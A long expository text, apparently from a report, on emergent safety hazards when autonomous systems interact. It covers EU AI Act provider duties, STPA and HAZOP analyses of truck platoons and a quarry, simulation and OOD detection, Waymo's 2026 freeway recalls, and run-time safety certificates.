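If the program was on the market before August 2028 and its design stayed the same, the Act's high-risk duties might never apply to its use in a private hospital. The exemption depends on changes in design, so it could continue despite the change in use that creates the danger in this case.

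### Do narrow statements let makers shift the blame?

A maker could write "for use only as a second reader" in its manual and then sell the program to hospitals that it knows have too few doctors to use it that way. When a patient dies at home, the maker can point to the manual, having earned income from these hospitals while proving the program safe only as a second reader.

Some legal rules favour the maker. Under American regulations, the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use solely because the company knows that doctors use its device that way. The AI Act requires a system's first provider to help whoever turns it into a high-risk system, by sharing documents and known failures and giving access for testing. The first provider is exempt if it has clearly ruled out such a change, for instance in the documentation.

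The main reply is that a manual isn't the only evidence of a system's purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment, interpret the Act's definition of intended purpose broadly. According to a passage quoted in Adam Leon Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026), if a system's documents present it as suitable for almost anything, the Commission would treat its intended purpose as including high-risk uses unless the documents consistently exclude them.

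The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes that a disclaimer in the terms and conditions would not be enough if the marketing encouraged high-risk uses. A brochure that promised "shorter queues with fewer doctors" would undermine the second-reader statement in the same way. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, thinks this may be a demanding standard for providers of general-purpose AI, many of which advertise their products for work such as recruitment. A provider could still meet it by removing those advertisements and excluding those uses everywhere, even if customers continued them.

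The duty to consider foreseeable misuse is a stronger protection, because it applies even if all the documents are consistent. Skipping the first reading is a foreseeable misuse, since overworked hospitals will be tempted to do it. The Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and not to rely on warnings alone. The maker could, for example, hide the program's marks until a doctor has entered a diagnosis. This would make it hard to skip the first reading by accident, although a hospital could still do so deliberately by having a clerk type "normal" every time.

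Monitoring could catch the clerk, because the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help to identify risks. If doctors usually take 40 seconds to read an image and one hospital's entries start arriving after two seconds, the provider has good reason to ask why. A provider that learns its system presents a serious enough risk must investigate immediately and inform the authorities. This monitoring works only if the provider can see the logs. If the program runs entirely on the hospital's own computers, the provider may have to rely on complaints.

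These protections should make blame-shifting considerably harder once they apply, at least for a product with one main use and a maker that can see how customers use it. They are weaker for hazards that arise when products interact, because the Act limits a provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If two makers' robots block a corridor, each maker may argue, sometimes correctly, that the other maker or the hospital should fix the problem.

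It is sometimes fair to hold the user responsible, because the hospital knows how many doctors are on duty and the maker doesn't. But the hospital can decide sensibly only if it has the relevant figures. The Act requires instructions to state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect. For a program intended as a second reader, the maker might reasonably give the 95% that doctors achieved with its help. The hospital would also need the 80% that the program achieved alone, but a maker concerned only with the intended purpose might see no reason to include it.

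## Finding and controlling emergent hazards before deployment

Engineers with a legal duty to consider other systems still need a way to find dangerous interactions before they happen. Many older methods of hazard analysis start from faults, so they work well for a failed brake but poorly for two robots that block a corridor while both operate as designed.

### Why tracing faults is not enough

In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts with an accident and works backwards through its possible causes to basic events, such as a broken sensor. Suppose a car may hit the one ahead if its brakes fail, which happens once in 10 million hours, or if its radar fails, which happens once in a million. The total is about 1.1 failures per million hours. That may be accurate for brakes and radar, but in the seven-car test by Gunter's group, a mild slowdown grew into hard braking without any such failure.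 The tree would include that hazard only if the engineer already knew that slowdowns can grow along a line of cars.

In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat built fault trees for an automated quarry and concluded that injuries, machine damage and mission failures come from communication or subsystem failures. This conclusion partly reflects their method, because most of the basic events in the trees are failures. One tree lists deadlock alongside failures of the control algorithm, although several haulers could deadlock while all their algorithms worked as written.

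Axelsson describes another way an accident can happen without a fault. Managers under pressure to save money may gradually reduce safety margins. A quarry could shorten the distance between haulers a little every month without trouble, until an ordinary variation in braking causes a collision.

### Step-by-step analysis with STAMP and STPA

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. A controller, which can be a computer, a driver or a company's management, sends control actions such as "accelerate" to the process it controls and receives feedback. It also has a process model, its picture of the current situation. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when all the equipment works. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, for example, the air traffic controller did not know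 what TCAS had told the crews.

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding hazards under this model. Axelsson and Kobetski, in *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking*, adapted STAMP to systems of systems and tried the result on truck platoons. One of their examples goes through these steps:

1. List the losses to avoid. The analyst includes only losses that come from being in a platoon, such as an injury to somebody in one of its trucks.
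2. Identify the hazards that could lead to each loss. Here, the hazard is too short a gap between two trucks. STAMP recommends at most a dozen hazards, to keep the analysis at a high level.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint. There must always be enough distance between consecutive trucks to avoid a collision.
4. Draw the control model. The bottom layer contains the trucks, their drivers and the added platooning equipment. Above them, a coordinator helps trucks to find each other and restricts platooning on bad roads. The top layer contains the trucks' owners and makers, the body that sets the common standards, and the coordinator's operator.
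5. Check how each control action could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time. In the example, a truck accelerates when the gap ahead is already at its lower limit.
6. Look for causes. The analyst traces information back through the controller to find out why it might give an unsafe command, and forward to find out why a correct command might have no effect. Here, the truck accelerates because its distance sensor gave a wrong measurement.
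7. Write requirements for particular members. Each truck must check its distance measurement against another source and return to manual control if they disagree.

A fault tree could also have found the bad sensor. The study's other example shows the advantage of STPA better because nothing in it is broken. The loss is that the platoon fails to save fuel, and the hazard is that the gap between trucks is too long. A following truck drops back because it is heavier than the lead truck and can't accelerate as fast. Axelsson and Kobetski propose arranging the trucks in order of increasing acceleration, having a truck that can't keep up signal the leader to accelerate more gently, or both.

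They point out that reducing one hazard requires longer gaps, while reducing the other requires shorter ones. The requirements can also create new problems. If trucks drive 10 metres apart at 80 km/h, each is only 0.45 seconds behind the next, which is less time than most drivers need to react. Returning to manual control at that distance could be dangerous, so the analyst would have to repeat the procedure for the handover. The order of the trucks also matters for braking. A lightly loaded truck with weak brakes might accelerate best and therefore go last, behind trucks that can stop sooner.

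#### Results and costs

Axelsson and Kobetski found that the method captured the platoon's risks well, though it was hard to avoid drifting into risks that belong to a single truck. They published only a few examples and did not compare the method with any other. Google's trial of STPA on the reliability of its services provides somewhat better evidence. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose discovery at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, but the effort was small.

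*A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for something as complex as helicopter operations. If any two requirements might conflict, as they do in the platoon, 2,000 requirements form about 2 million pairs to check. STAMP also discourages the probability estimates that might help analysts rank the requirements.

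Causes are harder to find when the controller is a neural network, because analysts can't read it as they would a hand-written rule. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret the steps of STPA for controllers that learned by trial and error.

#### Limits in a system of systems

STAMP needs a clear description of the system. Axelsson found that systems of systems often lack one, because the owners have to agree on functions and interfaces and may keep details secret for commercial reasons. Analysts then have to guess, or wait until it is too late to change much.

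STAMP also relies on a control model with a fixed structure, but trucks join and leave platoons all the time. With three makes of truck and platoons of two to five, there are 360 possible arrangements by make alone, and repeating the whole analysis for each would be impractical. Most of the work is manual, and Axelsson doubts that the analysis can keep up with owners who update their software every day.

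He also criticises STAMP for paying too little attention to self-reinforcing feedback. An analyst could draw a correct control model of San Francisco's robotaxis and their remote assistants without noticing that waiting cars may generate more requests for help.

### Guidewords at an automated quarry

At the quarry Baumgart and colleagues studied, driverless haulers carry rock from a mobile crusher to a fixed one. Each empty hauler waits at a decision point until a server gives it a mission. The hauler then loads either directly from the mobile crusher or from a wheel loader with a human driver. Traffic control software on the site keeps the haulers apart.

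The team's method, SafeSoS, describes such a site at three levels:

- The macro level covers the whole site and its surroundings. It includes vehicles that might drive in unexpectedly, and visitors or rescue crews who don't know how the site works. It also includes conditions such as ice and dust, and the site's different states, such as morning start-up and evening shutdown.
- The meso level covers interaction between members. The analyst records who sends messages to whom, whether they go through the server, and how one machine's state depends on another's.
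- The micro level covers a single machine, but only where its behaviour affects the whole.

An emergency stop involves all three levels. The analyst asks, at the macro level, when people might need it and how the site would restart; at the meso level, how the site operator's command reaches every machine; and at the micro level, what a hauler does when it receives the command.

The analyst then applies guidewords, short prompts for imagining how something could go wrong. They come from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), first developed for chemical plants. The table shows three of them applied to the wheel loader's position message and to the number of haulers. The message entries are based on the quarry analysis by Ul Muram and colleagues. Baumgart and colleagues apply MORE to the number of machines, and the other two entries in the hauler column extend the idea.

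| Guideword | Wheel loader's position message | Number of haulers |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The position never reaches a hauler, which may fail to keep a safe distance. | No hauler arrives at the mobile crusher, so the excavator has to stop feeding it. |
| MORE | The server receives repeated copies, which use up network capacity. | The site has more haulers than planned, and they compete for crushers, chargers and the network. |
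| LATE | A hauler relies on an old position. | A hauler enters the site before the server has added it to its list, so other machines get no warning of it. |

These entries can cause each other. Suppose that *n* machines each send their position to the server once a second, and the server forwards it to all the others. The network carries n + n(n − 1) = n² messages a second. If it can handle 100 messages a second, ten machines use all its capacity. Twelve machines produce 144, so the backlog grows by 44 messages every second. After ten seconds, a new message waits 4.4 seconds.

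If a hauler and the wheel loader approach each other at 10 km/h each, they get about 24 metres closer in that time. A rule that stops the hauler when the loader comes within 20 metres would act too late, and only the hauler's own sensors or the loader's driver could prevent a collision. An analyst who filled in the table one cell at a time might consider two extra haulers a minor production issue.

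Baumgart and colleagues added the guideword INCORRECT for a mission message that arrives on time and has the right length but contains the wrong route. They report that working through the site with designers and safety engineers revealed many potential risks they might otherwise have overlooked, including takeover by remote control.

An analysis that uses guidewords can still recommend a poor remedy. Ul Muram and colleagues list a person giving the wrong command as one possible cause of a wrong mission, and they recommend an efficient networking protocol as the remedy. But the protocol would still deliver the wrong command. Checking each route against a map of areas where people are working would probably help more.

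### Simulating many agents

Working through a table by hand is difficult when dozens of machines react to each other. An agent-based simulation models each machine or person as an agent with its own goals and a limited view of its surroundings. Soyez and colleagues also give agents roles in groups, such as the fleet on one quay, so the simulation can include changes in how a group is organised.

Engineers run the simulation many times while varying the number of agents, their starting positions, message delays, weather, faults and software versions. The number of combinations grows quickly. For the quarry, 11 fleet sizes, five message delays, four starting layouts, three mixes of software and six kinds of weather make 3,960 combinations. Running each combination 50 times to allow for chance takes 198,000 runs.

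Rare hazards may still not appear in simulation. Suppose haulers collide only when there is ice on a ramp, the network drops out and a service van is on the ramp, and each condition occurs independently in one run in 50. All three coincide in one run in 125,000, so engineers would need about 375,000 random runs for a 95% chance of at least one collision. If they put ice and a network dropout into every run, they need only about 150. They can then estimate the real frequency by dividing the observed frequency by 2,500. This works only if they already suspect ice and dropouts, which is a good reason to go through the guidewords before running the simulation.

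Engineers must also decide what counts as a problem, because software has to search the simulation logs for it. Ul Muram and colleagues point out that simulations can produce millions of logs, each with tens of thousands of entries, which is too much for an analyst to read. If the software looks only for collisions, it will report no problem when four haulers spend an hour waiting for each other.

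A simulator can show only the interactions its designers built into it. If a simulated car at a crossroads meets traffic that follows a fixed script and never waits, no deadlock can occur. If simulated remote assistants always answer within ten seconds, no queue can form. Even a model based on measurements can underestimate an effect, as the one fitted by Gunter's group did. A simulator can also show false hazards, such as a collision caused by a simplification that no real car shares.

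#### AI-generated edge cases

Language models can now suggest difficult test scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that used two models on one laptop to test a simulated robot. The robot had learned across 15 million training scenarios to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. One model wrote room layouts and the other criticised them. If the robot did badly in a layout, the system produced similar ones. Otherwise, it tried something new.

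The researchers compared this with two methods that placed tiles and obstacles at random. Each method produced 512 layouts, and the robot tried each layout 50 times. It succeeded in 82.0% of runs with one to ten random obstacles and 79.6% with five to ten. In the AI-written layouts, it succeeded less often and had more collisions.

One AI-written layout packed obstacles around the starting point. The robot had 144 collisions in 50 runs but finished its task 43 times. The AI system then revised the layout to leave a clear corridor. Collisions fell to 89, but the robot finished only 28 times, mostly because it ran out of time. Engineers who counted only collisions would have thought the new layout was easier.

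The comparison somewhat favours the AI system because it usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes broke the limit on obstacles. Random layouts with ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer test of whether the AI system's arrangements were especially difficult. The random methods covered the possible layouts more evenly, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both approaches.

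The study tested one robot among stationary obstacles, so it offers no direct evidence about emergent hazards. A similar system could vary the timing and behaviour of several robots, but there would be many more possible scenarios. The researchers plan to add moving obstacles.

### Design measures and their costs

Most remedies for emergent hazards are familiar to engineers, but many use up some of the capacity or savings that made combining the systems worthwhile.

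An interlock physically or automatically prevents one action while another is in progress. At the quarry, the mobile crusher has to pause while the next hauler moves under its conveyor belt. An interlock could also admit only one machine at a time to a narrow ramp. If the ramp is 200 metres long and haulers drive at 12 km/h, each crossing takes a minute, which allows 30 round trips an hour. If each hauler makes three round trips an hour, the ramp can serve at most ten. The interlock prevents head-on meetings on the ramp whatever software the haulers use, but if the exit sensor fails, the ramp stays closed and production stops.

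Greater spacing gives machines more time to react, but it takes up more road, and in a platoon it would remove most of the fuel saving.

A central coordinator can keep machines apart and break a deadlock by deciding which goes first. But if every hauler depends on one server that works 99.9% of the time, a quarry operating around the clock would stop for nearly nine hours a year. Members must also obey the coordinator, which is easier to ensure at a quarry than among competing haulage companies, which might want compensation for any fuel saving they give up.

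#### Spare capacity or a smaller fleet

In the invented example of San Francisco's queue, ten assistants could answer five requests a minute, but 800 cars sent eight a minute during the blackout. The company could prevent the backlog by having 16 assistants on duty, though on a normal day, with two requests a minute, they would be busy only a quarter of the time. It could instead keep ten assistants and limit the fleet to 500 cars, which would take 300 cars off the road every day because of a rare event.

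Six more assistants would probably cost much less than 300 idle cars, but either measure would only just meet average demand. The company would need a further margin for requests that arrive in bursts or take longer than usual.

#### Staged deployment

A company can start with a small fleet and add vehicles as evidence accumulates. This limits the harm from an unexpected hazard, but a small fleet may not reveal hazards that depend on fleet size. Fifty cars form 1,225 pairs, whereas 500 cars form 124,750. If both fleets use the same streets, the small fleet will have only about 1% as many encounters between its own cars in a month as the large one.

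Some hazards don't appear until demand exceeds a limit. In a blackout, 50 cars would send one request every two minutes, which ten assistants could handle easily. The company could learn more by reducing the number of assistants too. With 80 cars and one assistant, the ratio is the same as with 800 cars and ten assistants. In a simulated blackout, the backlog would reach nine cars after half an hour, and the last car would wait 18 minutes, the same wait as in the large fleet. The test would still miss most of the effect of cars blocking each other, because far fewer of them would be on the streets.

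Companies can also release software in stages. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, notes that running different versions offers some protection against a fault that would affect a whole fleet at once. It also lets a company try a change on a few vehicles. But vehicles still on the old version keep its known defects for longer, the new version may have unknown defects, and engineers have to test the versions together.

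### Gaps in guidance for single systems

Hawkins and colleagues wrote SACE for individual autonomous systems, not for groups of systems that collaborate. They recommend also consulting other guidance, including the Safety Critical Systems Club's SCSC-153B.

SCSC-153B fills part of the gap. It too is mainly about a single "platform", which it describes as typically one vehicle rather than a swarm, but three of its objectives concern other systems. Developers should identify everything that interacts with the platform and could affect its safety, show that these interactions preserve safety, and ensure that the platform stays safe if another system is unavailable or unreliable.

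The Safety Critical Systems Club warns in its guidance that the usual ways of identifying interactions might miss those between identical vehicles when a carmaker has sold many of them in one area. Developers should therefore justify how many vehicles they test together and in what starting conditions. The guidance doesn't give a number or a procedure for choosing one. The Club also acknowledges that the objectives in the guidance are based more on theory than on practice, and that it is often unclear how best to meet them.

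The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has also published objectives about interaction. *Controlling interactions with other systems* calls on developers to identify how interactions could cause unsafe behaviour and to manage them so that they don't. This goal is reasonable, but developers can only partly meet it if other companies keep their designs secret.

SCSC-153B suggests that a regulator could collect confidential information from all the manufacturers and simulate their vehicles together. This would deal with the secrecy that Axelsson found to be an obstacle to STAMP. However, the regulator would need enough staff and expertise to maintain the simulation through every software update, and SCSC-153B concedes that regulators may be unwilling or unable to do this.

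Alternatively, it suggests that each manufacturer treat other companies' systems as essentially unpredictable and test its own against a wide range of behaviour. This is feasible for a car in ordinary traffic, which can slow down and leave more room. But a truck in a platoon would then have to keep an ordinary following distance, which would defeat the platoon's purpose.

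## Keeping a system within its limits, and what happens outside them

A written limit prevents harm only if somebody or something detects when the system reaches it. In the hospital example, the limit of four robots during the morning peak has no effect unless a computer or a member of staff counts the robots using the lifts.

In Stage 7 of SACE, the University of York's guidance, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that a system recognises when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), crosses the boundary safely, and has a strategy for keeping risk low outside it. Developers must then verify that the finished system follows the strategy.

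A system can leave its ODD without making a mistake, as when a flash flood covers the road in front of a car. The boundary can also be vague. A farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow could start work in heavy rain that turns to sleet and then snow, with no clear moment when it should stop.

### Limits a system can sense, and limits it can't

A car can measure rain, but perhaps not in the units its ODD uses. In one of SACE's examples, the car relies on the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The wipers change to their fast setting in rain lighter than the permitted maximum, so the car can safely treat that change as the limit.

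Sensors are noisy and slow, so developers usually add a margin to the operating limits. A drone that can fly in steady winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a simpler limit of 12 km/h. This rules out some flights that would have been safe. If the wind fluctuates around 12 km/h, the drone might land and take off again every few minutes. A second, lower threshold for taking off again prevents this. For example, the drone could land at 12 km/h and wait until the wind has stayed below 9 km/h for five minutes.

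A closed road is different, because the people who closed it know about it long before a car's cameras can detect the cones. For urgent closures, California now lets emergency officials electronically ask a robotaxi company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News adds that a company whose cars break the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended. A car moving freely at 30 km/h can travel a kilometre in two minutes, but a car waiting for a remote assistant may not move.

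A single car can't detect how many others are waiting for help, as cars were during San Francisco's blackout. The company has to count the waiting cars and send that number to the rest of the fleet.

One way to do this is to use a permission that expires. Suppose the control centre sends every car a message every 30 seconds confirming that fewer than 20 cars are waiting for help. A car that has received no message for a minute takes no new passengers and looks for somewhere to park. The response has to be mild, because if cars stopped immediately when the messages did not arrive, one failed radio mast could stop every car in the district. If two companies' cars are blocking the same streets, neither company knows the total, so the city or a regulator would have to add up the counts.

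### Out-of-distribution detection

A neural network also has limits that nobody wrote down, because they come from the data it learned from. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector developed for Europe to show how these limits differ from those of the ODD:

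- A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD.
- A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data include too few pictures of it.
- The network may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

A detector that compares inputs with the training data will probably flag the Chinese sign and might flag the rare one. It could easily miss a sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign may look just like the training pictures.

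The inputs can also change while the correct answer for each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. If x is the image and y the correct label, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a network trained on daytime pictures may be used at night, when the images are much darker but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Hodge and colleagues also list faults inside the system as a cause, such as a blurred camera, so an alarm doesn't show whether the surroundings have changed or the camera is faulty.

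A typical detector gives each input a score, such as its distance from the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms.

#### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in 1,000 scenes is outside the domain, and a detector catches 95% of those scenes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of 100,000 scenes, 100 are outside and 99,900 inside. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. To make most of them right, developers would have to reduce false alarms a great deal without missing more real cases:

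| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

If a car checks one scene a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 36 false alarms an hour. A fleet of 800 cars would produce 480 a minute, but the ten assistants in the earlier queue example could answer only five a minute.

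Requiring two alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent. Two pictures taken a second apart show almost the same street, so whatever caused the first false alarm will often cause the second. With independent errors, the detector would still catch about 90% of outside scenes, and about 90% of its alarms would be correct.

A false alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic. In one test, the boundary that Christensen's group derived from aircraft data excluded about 40% of the valid conditions. An alarm based on that boundary would probably give false alarms less often than that in service, because the data should be densest where aircraft usually fly. But it would still be a poor reason to switch the system off automatically.

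The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the system does after an alarm. A car can slow down a little for two seconds many times a day without much harm. If it stopped on a motorway each time, the false alarms could easily be more dangerous than the unfamiliar scenes.

### Crossing the boundary

SACE describes four states, defined by whether a system is inside or outside its ODD and whether it is operating autonomously. The system is most at risk when it is outside its ODD and still operating autonomously. A system should never switch on its autonomous mode while outside its ODD, and SACE treats doing so as an error in detection or processing.

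Some systems move in and out of their operating limits many times on one journey. An autonomous ship might be able to navigate by itself only in wide channels. On a waterway of varying width, it would repeatedly hand control to the crew and take it back. It could keep control too long as the channel narrowed, or hand over control in a wide stretch when nobody on the bridge was ready. A route with wider channels would avoid some of these handovers.

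Handing control to a person takes longer than that person's reaction time. SACE cites experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 100 km/h, the car travels nearly a kilometre in that time, so cameras that detect fog 100 metres ahead give far too little warning. The car would need a weather report or a message from vehicles further along the road.

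People are also poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose skills they seldom practise. If they don't understand what a system is doing, they may take over when it is behaving safely. Hawkins and colleagues also warn about unclear authority, which contributed to the Überlingen collision.

Developers have to test both crossings of the boundary and approaches to it from either side. The system may detect the boundary too early, too late or when it isn't there, or keep using an outdated result for too long. If a car makes 300 test crossings and detects the boundary every time, its developers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of similar crossings. They would need another 300 crossings to test a different kind of boundary to the same standard. Some changes, such as rain turning to snow, are hard to reproduce that many times on the road,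 so developers do much of this testing in simulation.

### The minimal risk condition

A system outside its ODD needs what SACE calls a minimum risk strategy. The best strategy is often to return to the ODD. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car in weather outside its ODD can't change the weather, so it needs another strategy. Spacecraft have "safe modes" for this purpose. A satellite in safe mode turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and waits for commands.

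A road vehicle's strategy usually ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked off the road. Engineers and cities have reason to disagree about whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count. SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, allows it. Under that standard, the right response can be a stop in the vehicle's current path or a longer manoeuvre out of traffic, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

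There is good reason to allow a car to stop in its lane. A car that has lost its forward sensors may be more dangerous crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder than braking where it is. If the standard allowed only stops off the road, a car with a serious fault might have no permitted action.

But the danger of the stop depends on the road. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and good tyres on dry asphalt, a driver needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 98 metres from 100 km/h. A car stopped just beyond a motorway bend, where drivers can see it from only 60 metres away, is therefore a serious hazard, while on a quiet street it may only be a nuisance.

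The stop also moves risk from one group to another. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who bear a risk are often not the ones who decide whether it is acceptable. A stationary robotaxi may be safe for its passengers but not for other people. The stoppages of December 2025 showed that the risk to others grows with the number of cars that stop.

It seems reasonable to count a stop in a live lane as a temporary state with a time limit. The safety case would then state how soon the car will move or somebody will remove it, and how many cars can be stopped at once without exceeding that limit. A company could still argue that a particular stop was the least bad option, but it couldn't treat the emergency as over just because the car had stopped.

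### Waymo's recalls and freeway ban in 2026

Waymo's problems in 2026 show how these steps can fail on real roads. Much of the detail comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, so the explanations of causes are Waymo's own. Waymo owns the cars, and it can carry out a recall by changing their software or restricting where they drive.

The first of these recalls concerned floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), when a car on a faster road detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross, it could slow down without stopping. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

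#### The June recall

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger told CBS San Francisco his car had sped through a construction zone in May with police chasing it.

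Waymo restricted freeway driving again and notified NHTSA of the recall on 12 June. The new software improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which is a sensible response to an uncertain detection. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, as one would expect if cars with the same software met the same signs or cones. Some of the later entries might have been avoided if the first car to enter had alerted the others, but the filing does not give the times or exact places needed to check this.

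#### The November ban and recalls

The June remedy did not end the problem. Citing the later recall documents, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. Rivers also reports that on 10 November a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

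California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

Sources disagree about when three cars entered a closure on Route 101. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, whereas the recall documents date an entry by three cars to 9 November. The date matters because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). If the later date is right, the cars entered the closure after that update.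 KQED's report of 17 November placed the incident in the previous week, which fits 9 November better.

By 17 November, Waymo had suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reports that the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed with software before filing.

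#### Definition, recognition or behaviour?

| Failure | What the cars did | Where the fault probably lay |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes | Detected the water and slowed, but might not stop | Behaviour |
| Phoenix, April | Passed ramp-closure signs | Recognition, and too little advance information |
| Bay Area, May | Drove between cones | Recognition, wrong priorities, or both |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Entered lanes closed to traffic | Recognition and behaviour |
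| Police roadblock, November | Tried to overtake | Unclear from the public accounts |
| Police hand signals | Did not stay stopped | Behaviour, possibly recognition |

It is unclear from the filings whether the ODD was also badly defined, because they don't specify whether it included closed lanes. If the ODD allowed freeways with no exception for closed lanes, the cars were inside it and behaved wrongly. If it excluded closed lanes, the cars left it without detecting that they had.

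The California DMV (2025) proposed rules that would require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the stated domain. If a car can't recognise closed lanes, excluding them on paper would not meet that requirement, but the car could still meet it for freeways, because a map shows where they are. This probably explains why Waymo resorted to banning its cars from whole freeways, even though the trouble was confined to a small part of them.

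The cars still made the mistake with the June software, in eight incidents over 37 days. Without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether they made it less often than in May.

### Safety certificates exchanged on the road

So far, each system has monitored its own limits. A truck in a platoon also depends on limits that apply to the truck ahead, such as how hard that truck may brake, and these can change during a journey. Run-time safety certificates let systems that meet on the road exchange guarantees and the conditions attached to them. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software institute, developed a version called conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts.

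For each truck, engineers prepare several guarantees in advance, gather evidence for each, and write down what must be true for it to hold. On the road, the truck's computer only checks which conditions are currently met and sends the strongest guarantee they support. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, except that the trucks check on the road whether one truck's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption.

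Suppose two trucks travel at 80 km/h and the one behind can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the follower brakes, and a₁ and a₂ the braking rates of the leader and the follower, the gap has to be at least:

vτ + v²/2a₂ − v²/2a₁

The first term is the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The other two give the difference between the trucks' braking distances. The follower can then choose its gap from the guarantee it receives:

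| What the leader currently guarantees | Delay | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking of at most 5 m/s², with a radio warning | 0.3 seconds | 7 metres |
| Braking of at most 6 m/s², with a radio warning | 0.3 seconds | 15 metres |
| Braking of at most 6 m/s², with no radio warning | 0.8 seconds | 26 metres |
| Nothing, so the follower assumes up to 8 m/s² | 0.8 seconds | 36 metres |

Certificates let the follower stay close behind trucks that support close following and drop back behind others, instead of always having to leave 36 metres.

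The trucks are at risk when a guarantee ends. If the radio fails while they are 7 metres apart and the leader may then brake at 6 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 26 metres. The follower takes about ten seconds to open that gap if it drives 2 metres per second slower than the leader, and for most of that time no guarantee covers the pair. The leader can't be limited to gentle braking for those ten seconds, because a deer might run into the road. The trucks could keep a larger gap from the start, but that would give up some of the fuel saving the certificates were meant to allow.

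Competing makers would also have to agree on what each guarantee means. "At most 5 m/s²" might or might not cover emergency braking, or a fully loaded truck running downhill. A digital signature can prove which company issued a certificate, but not that the company tested the truck properly. If the follower crashes after relying on a false guarantee, a court may have to decide which maker is liable, and lawyers at both companies will probably want to settle the question of liability before the trucks exchange any guarantees.

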